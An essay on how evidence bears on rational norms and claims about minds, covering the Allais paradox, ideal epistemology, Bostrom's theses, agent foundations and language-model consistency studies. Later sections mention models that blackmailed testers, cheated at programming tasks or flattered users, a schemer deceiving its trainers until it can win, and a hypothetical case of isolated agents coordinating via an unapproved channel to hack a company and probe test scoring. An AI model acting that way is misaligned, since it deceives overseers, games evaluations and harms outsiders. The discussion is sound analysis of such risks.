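Allais's two choices are the best-known case in which a norm conflicts with people's judgement. Savage at first preferred A to B and D to C, a pair of preferences that no utilities for money can produce. He then imagined each option as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. With Allais's prizes, in millions of francs, the options look like this:

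| Ticket drawn | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 to 11 | 100 | 500 | 100 | 500 |
| 12 to 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Savage's *sure-thing principle*, his version of independence, is that a chooser should ignore any ticket that pays the same whichever option she takes. If we ignore tickets 12 to 100, the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D. Savage decided that he would want the certain 100 million if he knew the ticket was one of the first eleven, so he switched from D to C. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, quote him as saying that he had "corrected an error", although he granted that preferences are subjective and in an important sense can't be wrong.

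Allais thought the original choices were reasonable and the axiom was wrong. One argument for his view is that tickets 12 to 100 do matter, because they make A a guarantee, while C offers none. This is easy to miss in the table, where we tend to compare the options one row at a time.

Savage and Allais agreed that the axiom, the preference for A and the preference for D can't all stand. Savage gave up the preference for D, and Allais gave up the axiom. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in the 1950s that we justify rules of reasoning in this way, by adjusting rules and particular judgements until they agree. A considered judgement can therefore count against a norm, but how much depends on how firmly we hold each. A judgement deserves more weight if we still hold it when the same case is described in several ways. Savage no longer preferred D once the choices were set out in the table,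 but someone who values certainty could object that the table isn't a neutral description.

A sure loss would help to break the tie, and we can construct one. Suppose a woman with Allais's preferences holds option C and pays a small fee to swap it for D. An official then announces whether the ticket is one of the first eleven. If it isn't, she gets nothing and loses her fee. If it is, she has a 10 in 11 chance of 500 million, and a trader offers to swap this for a certain 100 million in return for another fee. If she prefers the certainty, she pays and ends up with what C would have given her, minus two fees. But she can avoid this loss by foreseeing the second swap or by sticking to D. The example therefore counts only against violating the axiom in a short-sighted way.

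Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2021) defend Savage's reasoning against the philosophical criticism that people can't become rational through reasoning. But they argue that it doesn't show that behavioural scientists can identify and counteract errors in other people's choices. Savage was revising his own preferences to fit a principle he already accepted.

### Asking people which they would keep

Savage also had a theory to defend. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave choices like Allais's to 29 people with no theory to defend. They showed each person an argument for the choices he or she had not made, then asked everyone to choose again. Violating the axiom remained the most common response. However, the group was small and the prizes were imaginary.

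A later team repeated the test for real money with 147 volunteers recruited through the University of Osnabrück. At first, 87 people complied with the sure-thing principle and 60 violated it. The violators then read Savage's argument and the others read Allais's. On the second attempt, 32 of the 60 original violators complied and 33 of the other 87 people violated the principle, making 61 violators in total. The two kinds of violation had been about equally common at first, but now 50 people made Allais's pair of choices and 11 made the opposite pair.

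Part of that imbalance came from the design, because nobody read an argument for the opposite pair. Everyone read an argument, so we also can't tell how many people would have changed their answers without reading one. But if reflection reliably led people to Savage's axiom, the number of violators should have fallen, and it didn't.

Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people about the axioms before showing them any particular choice. They recruited 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, and presented six axioms as simple rules about coloured circles that stood for gambles. For each rule, participants decided whether to have it applied to their choices or to choose for themselves, knowing that this could determine their pay. To check whether participants would accept any rule they were given, they also included the opposite of each axiom. The opposite of independence, for example, reverses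 a person's preference between two gambles whenever both are mixed with a third.

Of the participants, 83 per cent accepted independence and 14 per cent accepted its opposite. Yet 75 per cent of those who accepted independence later violated it at least once. Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed people each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the gambles they had chosen, and let them change the rule, the choices, both or neither. They also ran a shorter version online with 500 people.

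| Rule violated | Violations | Changed gambles to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Opposite of independence, laboratory | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

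Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that people often regard their violations of axioms as mistakes, though they warn against generalising. The online figures give little support to that conclusion for independence. People changed their gambles to fit a deliberately absurd rule as often as to fit Savage's, so the changes may show only a willingness to follow rules. The comparison is imperfect because people who accepted the absurd rule tended to understand the task less well. But better reasoners didn't favour the axiom either. Among people with above-average scores on a test that catches hasty answers, 30 per cent dropped independence and 27 per cent changed their gambles to fit it.

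Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time, taking into account that each person had given several answers. People corrected violations of an axiom significantly more often than violations of its opposite in only two cases. One was transitivity, which forbids circular preferences. The other requires someone who picks fish from a menu of fish, steak and pasta to still pick fish when pasta is unavailable. The researchers then tested this second axiom online with 451 new people. On average, people corrected 21 per cent of their violations of the axiom, but only 7 per cent of their violations of its opposite.

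They found no such evidence for independence, but people can fail to correct a violation without rejecting the axiom. Independence involves mixtures of gambles, and Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not see that they have violated it even when told. An experimenter could check this by asking participants to explain the conflict in their own words before they decide what to change.

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) suggests that expected utility theory may not be an adequate norm if people deliberately keep violating it and regard their violations as rational. This assumes that a norm has authority only over people who would accept it on reflection. That assumption is false for the question about Linda. Even if every student stuck to the popular answer after a full explanation, there couldn't be more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. No such fact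 shows that the choices in Allais's problem are mistaken, so people's reflective judgements carry more weight there. But a majority judgement doesn't settle the matter, since the majority may have missed something.

The experiments are better evidence on defenders' claims about people. One claim is that anyone who understands the sure-thing principle will accept it, and the results from Osnabrück count against that. Friedman and Savage suggested another in 1952, that the appeal of the axioms is indirect evidence that people obey them. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory, people violated axioms 30 per cent of the time when they had accepted them and 24 per cent of the time when they had not. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the data give no sign that accepting an axiom makes people more likely to obey it.

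Revised choices may also give a better measure of how much risk people want to take. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) sought such a measure in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* by letting people reconsider choices that violate the axioms. Whether the revised answers are a better guide depends on why people changed them, and the online figures show that some people will change their answers to fit almost any rule.

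### Ideals that nobody can meet

Another objection is that an ideal is useless to reasoners who can't reach it. Nobody can check 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of beliefs for consistency. Jennifer Carr's *Why Ideal Epistemology?* defends studying what a thinker with unlimited memory and computing power would believe. Critics ask why anyone should work out norms for "fictional creatures in distant possible worlds". Carr replies that the norms apply to actual people, even though they fail to satisfy them. If she is right, the second premise of the numbered argument is false of these theories, because real minds are among their subjects.

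Critics also accuse ideal epistemology of changing the subject. Many of us are rational by everyday standards but none of us is by ideal ones, so "rational" seems to have two meanings. Carr answers that what someone ought to do depends both on a ranking of the possibilities and on which circumstances we treat as fixed. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock, but given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true under the same library rules. Likewise, a thinker ought never to forget evidence, but if she has forgotten some, her beliefs ought to fit what she remembers. The volunteer with the urns ought to answer 97 per cent, but given that she remembers only five balls, she ought to answer 30 per cent.

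The complaint that ideal norms demand the impossible relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can". Carr points out that everyday standards don't excuse every inability. Some people have the delusion that one of their limbs belongs to somebody else, and no proof changes their minds. They can't believe otherwise, in one sense of "can", but their belief is still irrational.

But if inability is no excuse, it is hard to see why rationality doesn't require us to know everything. Part of Carr's answer is that a norm of believing every actual truth would defeat itself. Suppose it is raining and you aren't sure that it is. The norm would require you to believe both that it is raining and that you are unsure whether it is. But once you are sure that it is raining, your belief that you are unsure is false.

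Carr also considers an objection based on the economist Amartya Sen's remark that a hiker can compare two mountains without knowing which is the tallest in the world. She replies that our everyday standards depend partly on convention. For example, if someone leaps straight from the axioms of arithmetic to the theorem that every whole number is the sum of four squares, we would call it a lucky guess, even though that inference can never lead from truth to falsehood. We also excuse forgetfulness but not prejudice, although both are widespread and people can reduce both. She argues that only the ideal is free of such arbitrary choices.

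This gives theorists a reason to study the ideal, but it is less help to someone choosing between two shortcuts. Carr herself denies that the reasoning closest to the ideal is always the best. For example, someone who started with unreasonable priors should abandon them, even though this breaks the ideal rule for updating. The objection that the ideal is useless is therefore a good one against offering it as step-by-step advice, but a poor one against using it as a standard of measurement, as psychologists do when they calculate how efficiently people read.

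### Factual claims attached to a norm

People who recommend a norm often add that following it will do some good. For example, someone might recommend the norm that your probabilities for rain and no rain should add up to 100 per cent, and add that forecasters who follow it are more accurate. That added claim is about forecasters, and anyone with weather records can test it.

The arguments for the norm don't guarantee that the factual claim is true. The forecaster who gives 60 per cent to both rain and no rain has a penalty of 0.52 every day. A colleague who always says 10 per cent for rain and 90 per cent for no rain obeys the rule. If it rains on seven days out of ten, her average penalty is 0.7 × 1.62 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 1.14, more than twice as high. The first forecaster would improve by switching to 50 and 50, but would do much worse by copying the colleague. Whether the rule helps real forecasters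 depends on how they change their numbers to comply with it.

Welton Chang, Eva Chen, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock tested a broader claim of this kind in a forecasting tournament about world events. They randomly assigned some participants to less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning. Over four years, the trained forecasters were 6 to 11 per cent more accurate than the untrained ones, measured by a squared penalty like Joyce's. The training combined several pieces of advice, so the result doesn't show how much any single rule contributed.

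If the training had made no difference, that would have been evidence against the claim that teaching the rules of probability in this way improves forecasts. It would not have refuted the rules themselves, since the participants might have applied them badly. A teacher who responded that the rules are only a standard would have defended the rules but given up the claim that had persuaded people to take the course.

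## Claims about all possible minds

The rules of probability set out how a forecaster should reason, so her mistakes don't refute them. Theorists of generic minds usually make descriptive claims instead, about what any agent would do or what some agent could do. Whether a fact about a person, a dog or a program can contradict such a claim depends mostly on the claim's logical form.

| Claim | What would establish it | What would refute it |
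|---|---|---|
| Every mind has P | A proof from the definition of a mind | One mind without P, including a human one |
| Some possible mind has P | One working example | A proof that no mind could have P |
| Most possible minds have P | A stated way of weighting minds, then a proof or a count | The opposite result under the same weighting |
| Any mind that meets D does P | A proof from D | One mind that meets D but doesn't do P |

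### Every, some, most and any

A claim about all possible minds must also hold for real people, because people are possible minds. For example, a toddler who still enjoys a story after hearing it a hundred times refutes the claim that every mind tires of a story it has heard that often. Broader claims are easier to refute because more real cases could contradict them.

A merely possible mind can also be a counterexample to a claim about all possible minds, if we can show that it is possible. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky (2008) uses one against the hope that some argument would persuade every mind. Suppose a machine registers agreement by setting a transistor to +3 volts. An engineer could build a nearly identical machine in which a little grey man climbs out of a trapdoor at that moment and sets the transistor to −3 volts, so that this machine receives the same argument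 and doesn't agree.

Yudkowsky also argues from the number of possible minds. If we consider only minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or less, a universal claim has about 2 to the power of a trillion chances to be false, a number with some 300 billion digits. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that any particular universal claim is false, because all those minds may share a limitation. For example, it follows from a proof Alan Turing published in 1936 that no program, however long, can correctly work out for every program whether it will ever stop.

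"Some possible mind can beat the world chess champion" is an existence claim. IBM's engineers established it in 1997, when their computer Deep Blue won a match against Garry Kasparov. Decades of weaker programs had not refuted it, just as no finite search could refute the claim that a perpetual motion machine exists somewhere. But failed attempts do count a little against an existence claim if they would probably have succeeded had the thing been feasible.

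A claim about most possible minds has no definite meaning until someone says how to weight them. For example, half the whole numbers are even when they are listed as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and so on, but only a third are even when they are listed as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, although both lists contain every whole number exactly once. If there are infinitely many possible minds, as Yampolskiy argues, "most" has the same problem. A theorist might give shorter programs more weight, or weight minds by how often a certain kind of training produces them, and the choice could change what is true of most minds. Once she has chosen a weighting, other people can draw a sample and count how many minds fit the claim.

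"Any animal that wants its dinner will go round a fence to get it" is a conditional claim. Suppose a dog sits down in front of the fence. If an observer concludes from this that the dog didn't want its dinner, no dog's behaviour could refute the claim. To test it, the observer needs a separate check of whether the dog wanted its dinner, such as whether it has eaten today and whether it ran to the bowl when there was no fence.

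Calculation alone can sometimes refute a conditional claim. Suppose someone claims that any mind that obeys Bayes's rule will expect another red ball after drawing four red balls and one white from a barrel. Yudkowsky points out that such a mind may give red a probability of 5/7 or 2/7, depending on its prior. A mind with no idea of the proportions could reach 5/7. A mind that knows the barrel began with six balls of each colour, and that nobody has put any back, gives 2/7, because two red and five white balls remain.

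### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed two of the best-known claims about minds in general. One is the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a mind of more or less any intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake (Bostrom 2012, *The Superintelligent Will*). He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. For example, a highly intelligent mind could have counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as its only final goal.

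The orthogonality thesis claims, for every combination of intelligence and goal, that a mind with that combination could exist. Programmers can establish some of these claims. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score a chess program gives to each position, the program will look just as many moves ahead for ways to lose, but this establishes the thesis only for skill at chess. If engineers tried and failed to build a highly intelligent machine whose goal was to count grains of sand, their failure would not refute the thesis. A proof that great intelligence excludes certain goals would count against it.

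Bostrom allows some exceptions to his thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The phrase "more or less" in the thesis covers these cases, but it also makes it unclear how many exceptions would refute the thesis.

The orthogonality thesis also depends on how Nick Bostrom defines intelligence. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be superb at planning. If "intelligent" meant having sensible goals, the thesis would be false by definition.

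The orthogonality thesis implies very little about the minds people will build, and Bostrom says it doesn't imply that arbitrary goals would be easy to give to a machine. But he also writes that an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. Evidence bears on this second claim because it is about engineering. Developers have since produced their most capable general systems by training them on human writing, while nobody has built an equally capable system whose only goal is to count sand. This evidence is not decisive, because researchers disagree about whether systems trained on human writing have human-like values or just imitate people who do.

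Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some intermediate goals, such as staying in existence, would help an agent across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The thesis combines a claim about goals with a conditional claim about agents.

The claim about goals depends on how the goals are weighted. Suppose an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it wants most, staying on is best for three-quarters of goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind in 2021. But if designers give half of their agents the goal of switching off, staying on is best for only half of them. The theorem would still be correct, but its weighting wouldn't match the agents that exist.

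The conditional claim is about what agents do, whatever they feel. In Bostrom's example, people file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with many of their goals, though we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to file. An observer therefore only has to check whether they file.

Humans are also an awkward case for the thesis. An agent has a reason to protect its present final goals, since it is less likely to achieve them if it later stops wanting to. Yet people often seem happy to let their values drift. Bostrom suggests that this may be because we don't know precisely what our values are. A psychologist could test this auxiliary assumption by checking whether people who can state their aims precisely resist changing them more than others do.

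Bostrom lists further exceptions, such as an agent that adopts a new final goal of keeping its promises because nobody will trade with it otherwise. Each exception narrows the claim, but he describes them in advance, so an observer can look for signs of them instead of inventing an exception after the claim fails.

### Altair's case against experiments

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what agents are and how they behave, whatever they are made of. Most people who work on it hope to make powerful AI safer. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) describes his own work as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. He wants to understand something real, but he spends his time reading mathematics books and trying to prove theorems. He finds it hard to see how an experiment would help.

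One reason he gives is that the powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist, and he thinks building one to experiment on would be too dangerous. Another is that existing AI models don't display what he is studying. He also thinks researchers already have the information they need. Physicists observe phenomena and look for the laws behind them, but he argues that with AI we already know the laws, which are the mathematics of computation and learning, and have to work out which phenomena will follow.

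Altair's main analogy is computability theory, the study of what any computer could calculate. He doubts that Archimedes could have discovered it, because nothing in Archimedes' life would have suggested the idea of a computing machine. But he thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked it out without knowing about transistors. Researchers also worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had built a quantum computer.

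Altair also suggests that Turing was trying to understand computation to build better computers. Two readers of the essay, gjm and dsj, doubted this. They thought Turing had developed his theory to solve a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert, and that his practical work followed from the theory. Altair said he wasn't very confident of his version.

The history supports part of his case but also weakens it. In 1936 a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations. Turing argued for his definition by considering what such a person can do with pencil and squared paper. She sees only a few symbols at once and has a limited number of states of mind. Turing had observations of a real target, though he ran no experiments. He also claimed that his machines can calculate anything a person can calculate by following fixed rules. In Giere's terms, this claim is a theoretical hypothesis,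 and a person who followed fixed rules and reliably calculated something the machines cannot would refute it.

*Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* (2026) makes a related distinction between claims that depend on facts about our universe and claims that don't. Mathematicians can prove, without using any such facts, that Turing's machines and the logician Alonzo Church's very different system calculate the same things. But the claim that only *polynomial-time* problems are practical to solve is about our universe. A problem is polynomial-time if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input.

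That claim has exceptions in both directions. An anonymous critic of Altair pointed out that a polynomial-time method may still be too slow to use. If it takes 10³⁰ steps for each item in a list, a computer that performs a trillion steps a second needs more than 30 billion years for one item. Similarly, a theory of agents could have correct theorems that apply to real agents only after a very long time or at a very large size.

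### Humans and AI systems as test cases

The same critic objected that Altair already has agents to study. Humans are generally intelligent and sometimes pursue goals, and researchers can cheaply run repeated experiments on AI models. The critic asked why a theory of agents that explains nothing about either should be expected to describe the first powerful AI. The critic particularly wanted to know which aspects of human thought fit the description of an agent and which don't.

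This objection is strong against a claim about every agent but weaker against a claim about agents that meet a demanding condition. An inconsistent person doesn't refute a theorem that applies only to agents that never contradict themselves. But the theorist has to explain why a future AI would meet that condition, or how quickly the theorem's errors shrink as an agent gets closer to meeting it.

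Altair replied that he hadn't meant to reject all contact with reality. He said he constantly worried about whether his assumptions matched it, and would look for ways to apply a theory once it made strong claims. After more than three years of work, he didn't have such a theory yet and thought it might take a few more years. This is a reasonable excuse for the lack of tests so far, but it means the work doesn't yet support any conclusion about powerful AI.

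The two sides also disagreed about the history of science. The critic argued that we remember the rare pieces of abstract mathematics that became useful and forget the rest. Computation may also be unusual in having such a neat definition. Another reader, aysja, answered that most experiments are forgotten too, and that thought experiments have produced many of science's central concepts, including Einstein's account of simultaneity. The critic replied that those ideas succeeded only because scientists later checked them. Both may be right, because thought experiments could be a good way to find concepts without being a good way to test them.

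Nate Showell compared agent foundations to string theory, which describes matter at scales far too small for any present experiment. He thought agent foundations was also untestable because of its choice of subject, idealised superintelligent systems. Altair answered that he wants a general theory of agency that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and Showell said he would like to see some of those predictions.

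Another reader, Mitchell Porter, explained that many versions of string theory contain the known particles, and that the real test is whether a version gives them the right masses. Those masses are hard to calculate, so string theory is hard to test partly because it is hard to derive predictions from it. Agent foundations is at a similar stage if Altair's description of his own work is typical.

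The analogy with computation partly persuaded Mateusz Bagiński. But he thought a theory of agents might instead resemble the study of complex systems, where researchers prove some neat results and otherwise have to observe and simulate. Surprising observations also guide theory in that field. For example, biologists had noticed a regular relation between animals' size and metabolism long before Geoffrey West and others derived it from the networks that distribute resources through the body. Bagiński concluded that we can't know in advance which kind of theory we will need.

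### The demand for empirical grounding

*Bunk in AF* (Fernand0, 2026) rejects the compromise of continuing with agent foundations but demanding more empirical grounding, and calls that demand meaningless. On this view, agent foundations can exist only as a non-empirical field, like computability theory, which people apply when they build a computer but which gains no theorem from it.

Fernand0 imagines two people, Bob and Alice, who agree that the field contains some worthless work and that data would improve some of it. Bob thinks the whole field is an illusion and wants to save the valuable parts by making them empirical. Alice expects false starts in a young field and doesn't mind if some of them become useful empirical research elsewhere. Both reject the compromise, and we can infer little about what either believes from their agreement about the worthless work.

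The argument is right that theorems need no experiments. But people who ask for empirical grounding often want reasons to think that a given definition fits the systems we care about. Unlike mathematicians who study the Game of Life for its own sake, Altair should give such reasons, because he says the entire purpose of his research is to reduce the risk from AI.

*Toward a Kantian refutation* discusses how agent foundations could be refuted without experiments. Immanuel Kant argued that there are only three relevant concepts of God and that none has enough content to support a proof of God's existence. A critic of agent foundations could similarly try to list every way of defining agency, from the most abstract to the most physical, and show that none has enough content for useful theorems. Nobody has done this. The claim that there is a useful mathematical theory of agents in general is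 an existence claim, so years without a result count against it only slightly.

### Momentum or fitness

In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo described a disagreement behind many of these disputes, about whether intelligence is more like momentum or biological fitness. Both are useful concepts. Physicists can define momentum with a short equation and prove things about it, but biologists cannot write a simple equation for an animal's fitness in terms of its traits, because fitness depends on nearly everything about the animal and its surroundings. Ngo called the view that intelligence is more like momentum "realism about rationality", and he was sceptical of it.

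Ngo has since changed his mind. In the discussion of Altair's essay, he wrote that he now basically endorses something very close to that view, and that we should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. His change of mind is some evidence for the view because he knew the opposing case well, but how much depends on his reasons.

The comparison suggests a test. A physicist who measures an object's mass and speed can predict its behaviour in many different collisions. If rationality is like momentum, a few measurements from one kind of task should predict an agent's behaviour in very different ones, but if it is like fitness, researchers will have to measure it again for each kind of task. The answer might also differ between agents, or between parts of what we call rationality.

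### Solomonoff induction and language models

One idealised mind from this field has already been the subject of a prediction about real systems. *Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, predicts a sequence by considering every program that could have produced it. A program of n bits gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. The weight of a sequence x is

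M(x) = the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all programs whose output begins with x,

and the probability that the next symbol is s is M(xs) / M(x), apart from a correction that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the sequence so far is 01 repeated ten times, and that a 10-bit program prints 01 for ever while a 30-bit program prints 01 ten times and then only ones. The shorter program has 2²⁰, or about a million, times the weight of the longer one. If these were the only two programs, the ideal predictor would assign a probability of almost 1 to the next digit being 0.

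No computer can carry out the full calculation, because some programs run for ever without printing anything and there is no general way to identify them. But if a computer could simulate the process that generates the data, the ideal predictor's total disadvantage compared with someone who knew the process stays below a fixed limit, however long the sequence gets. The limit depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the process.

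Cole Wyeth wrote in reply to Altair's essay that he had predicted that language models would be reasonably good at predicting sequences drawn from this distribution without extra training for the task, and that they apparently are. He also cited a 2025 paper by Peter Bloem, who found that training models on the output of random computations before training them on real data improved their later performance at predicting text. Wyeth took the two results together as some evidence, though "very loose", that language models approximate Solomonoff induction as they process input.

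His prediction could have failed, so this is more than a comparison made after the fact. But other hypotheses also predict success, so the likelihood ratio is probably modest. Any flexible learner that notices repeated and nested patterns should do fairly well on sequences produced by short programs and benefit from practising on them.

The ideal predictor's expectations also depend on the choice of programming language. In a language with a very short command for "01 ten times, then ones", it would expect 1 next. The choice matters less as the sequence gets longer, but for short sequences a suitable language could make almost any prediction agree with the ideal. Armstrong and Mindermann faced the same difficulty when they measured the simplicity of explanations. A researcher who wants to test whether a language model approximates Solomonoff induction therefore has to choose the language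 before seeing the model's predictions.

She should also use sequences that a rival would predict badly. For example, writing the whole numbers in binary with no gaps gives 11011100101... A short program produces this sequence, but someone who only counts which digit usually follows the last few will predict it little better than chance. To rule out memorisation, she would need variations that the model is unlikely to have seen in training.

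### How consistent language models' choices are

Researchers have also tested whether language models choose consistently. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, using a list of several hundred outcomes described in words. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for some randomness. In their formula, the probability that a model prefers x to y is

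Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had circular preferences less often, and that the fitted utilities predicted more of their choices. Larger models' utilities for gambles were also closer to the average utility of the possible results. They concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

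These results could have been different because utility could depend only on the outcomes as described. If utility may depend on the whole history, a utility function can fit any behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues also measured general ability with a separate test of knowledge, rather than by consistency, so they could check whether more capable models were more consistent.

Critics doubted that the answers reveal stable values. In the same year Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models' answers to questions about values often changed with the format of the question. They also argued that forcing a model to choose between two options can create an apparent preference between lives in different countries, and that this preference weakens when the model is allowed to express indifference. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders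 and averaged the answers, so a model that always chose the option listed first would seem indifferent even though its answers conflict.

Yiting Chen and colleagues had found something similar in 2023, when they gave a version of GPT budgeting tasks like the one with rice and beans. Its choices were more consistent than those of human participants, but they became less consistent when the researchers described the prices differently. An agent with stable preferences over quantities should make the same choices however the prices are worded.

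In January 2026 Alexander Hägele and colleagues reported results on a different kind of consistency. When a model attempts the same task many times, its errors may all point the same way or scatter. They measured *incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from scatter,

variance / (bias² + variance),

where bias is the average error. If the correct answer is 100, a model that always answers 110 has an incoherence of 0, while one that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has an incoherence of 1. The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. The effect of size varied between experiments, and in several of them larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones.

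This doesn't contradict Mazeika and colleagues, because a model may rank outcomes consistently in one-line questions and still fail erratically during long tasks. But it means that "abler minds are more coherent" combines several claims. *Toward a Kantian refutation* quotes a proposal for a study that would separate the properties people call coherence and test which ones increase with ability.

Even a perfect result for language models would be weak evidence about minds in general. These models have learnt from much of the same human writing, so they are not independent examples. Larger models may be more consistent simply because they are better at imitating a person with settled opinions. A researcher could test this by training models of different sizes on choices made by people who often contradict themselves. If the larger models contradicted themselves as often as those people do,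 imitation would be the better explanation.

### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

The dispute over evidence became public in the autumn of 2025, after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book arguing that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied on behalf of Mechanize, an AI company, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for direct evidence of an unfriendly superintelligence, but they call a theory about training "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligent systems and none about earlier ones. They compare such work to theology, because it develops long arguments about ideal, extremely powerful beings that don't exist.

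Yudkowsky and Soares argue that many goals could make an AI enjoy playing a friendly role, and that most of these would lead to disaster if a powerful AI pursued them hard. Barnett and colleagues respond with the example of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. They say one could claim that most possible goals related to sharing cookies are not generous, but nobody concludes from this that she is a poisoner.

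We trust her because we weight goals by how common they are among colleagues, and hardly any are poisoners. The example shows that counting possible goals is useless without the right weighting. It doesn't show that AI systems are trustworthy, because we have much less experience of which goals their training produces. Yudkowsky and Soares would need reasons to think that training makes the dangerous goals common, and their critics would need reasons to think that it makes them rare.

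Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence from existing systems, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated at programming tasks or flattered users excessively. They attribute these behaviours to "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that the behaviours are all distinctly human and so fit a theory of "human drives" better. If they are right, the two theories make different predictions and the evidence counts against the theory of alien drives, which is therefore not strictly unfalsifiable.

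A more defensible version of the charge concerns how the theory's supporters respond to evidence. According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee how easily developers would get language models to behave amicably, and later said their theory had been compatible with this all along. Popper made the same complaint about theories that explain every case after the fact. The theory of human drives has a similar weakness, since people have done almost everything and an AI trained on their writing could have learnt any of it. Both sides would need to specify in advance which behaviours would count as alien.

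Readers who discussed the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that it recognises only one kind of evidence. One of them argued that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that a lack of empirical evidence therefore does not answer an argument that a future system would pose certain risks. The same reader said that experiments that deliberately produce bad behaviour are meant to show only that it is plausible. Another reader thought the dispute about alien preferences was irrelevant, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be dangerous.

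The premises of a valid argument may need testing by experiment, even though its validity does not. "An AI that could gain from deceiving its trainers, and knows it, will deceive them" is a conditional claim about real systems, so researchers can look for systems that meet the condition and check whether they deceive. Defenders of the claim can reply that a sensible schemer would behave well until it could win. Good behaviour now is then only weak evidence against the claim, provided that defenders don't also count bad behaviour now as evidence for it.

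Suppose serious misbehaviour in this year's tests has a probability of 0.3 under the theory of alien drives and 0.1 under a rival theory. If the misbehaviour occurs, it favours the theory of alien drives by 3 to 1. If it doesn't, its absence favours the rival by 0.9 to 0.7, or about 1.3 to 1. Someone who counts misbehaviour as evidence for the theory of alien drives therefore has to count a year without it as weaker evidence against that theory.

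### What a single incident could show

Suppose a developer tests the hacking skills of several hundred AI agents and intends to keep them isolated. The agents exchange messages through an unapproved channel, and most of them help break into another company's computers. Their messages suggest that they mainly want to find out how the test is scored.

One such incident would establish the existence claim that AI agents can coordinate an attack on outsiders without being asked to. It would also refute the universal claim that systems trained with current methods never do this, and weaken one of Altair's reasons for not experimenting on existing models. In 2025 he wrote that they didn't display the phenomenon he wanted to understand, but agents that worked together towards an unapproved goal would seem to display at least some of it.

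We would learn little about most possible minds from the incident, however many agents took part. If they all ran on the same few models, we would learn hardly more about minds in general from hundreds of them than from a handful. The incident also would not show that such agents want to kill everyone, or that agents trained differently would have done the same.

If agents tried to find out how a test was scored, this would be limited evidence for instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with many different goals tend to pursue some of the same means. Knowing how a test is scored helps with many goals, so the thesis gives some reason to expect agents to look for that knowledge. But they might also look for it out of habit, if similar tricks had earned high scores in training. Researchers could compare these explanations in a sealed simulation by giving the same agents a variety of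 goals, including some for which knowledge of the scoring would be useless. If the agents went after the scoring system even when given those goals, habit would be the better explanation.
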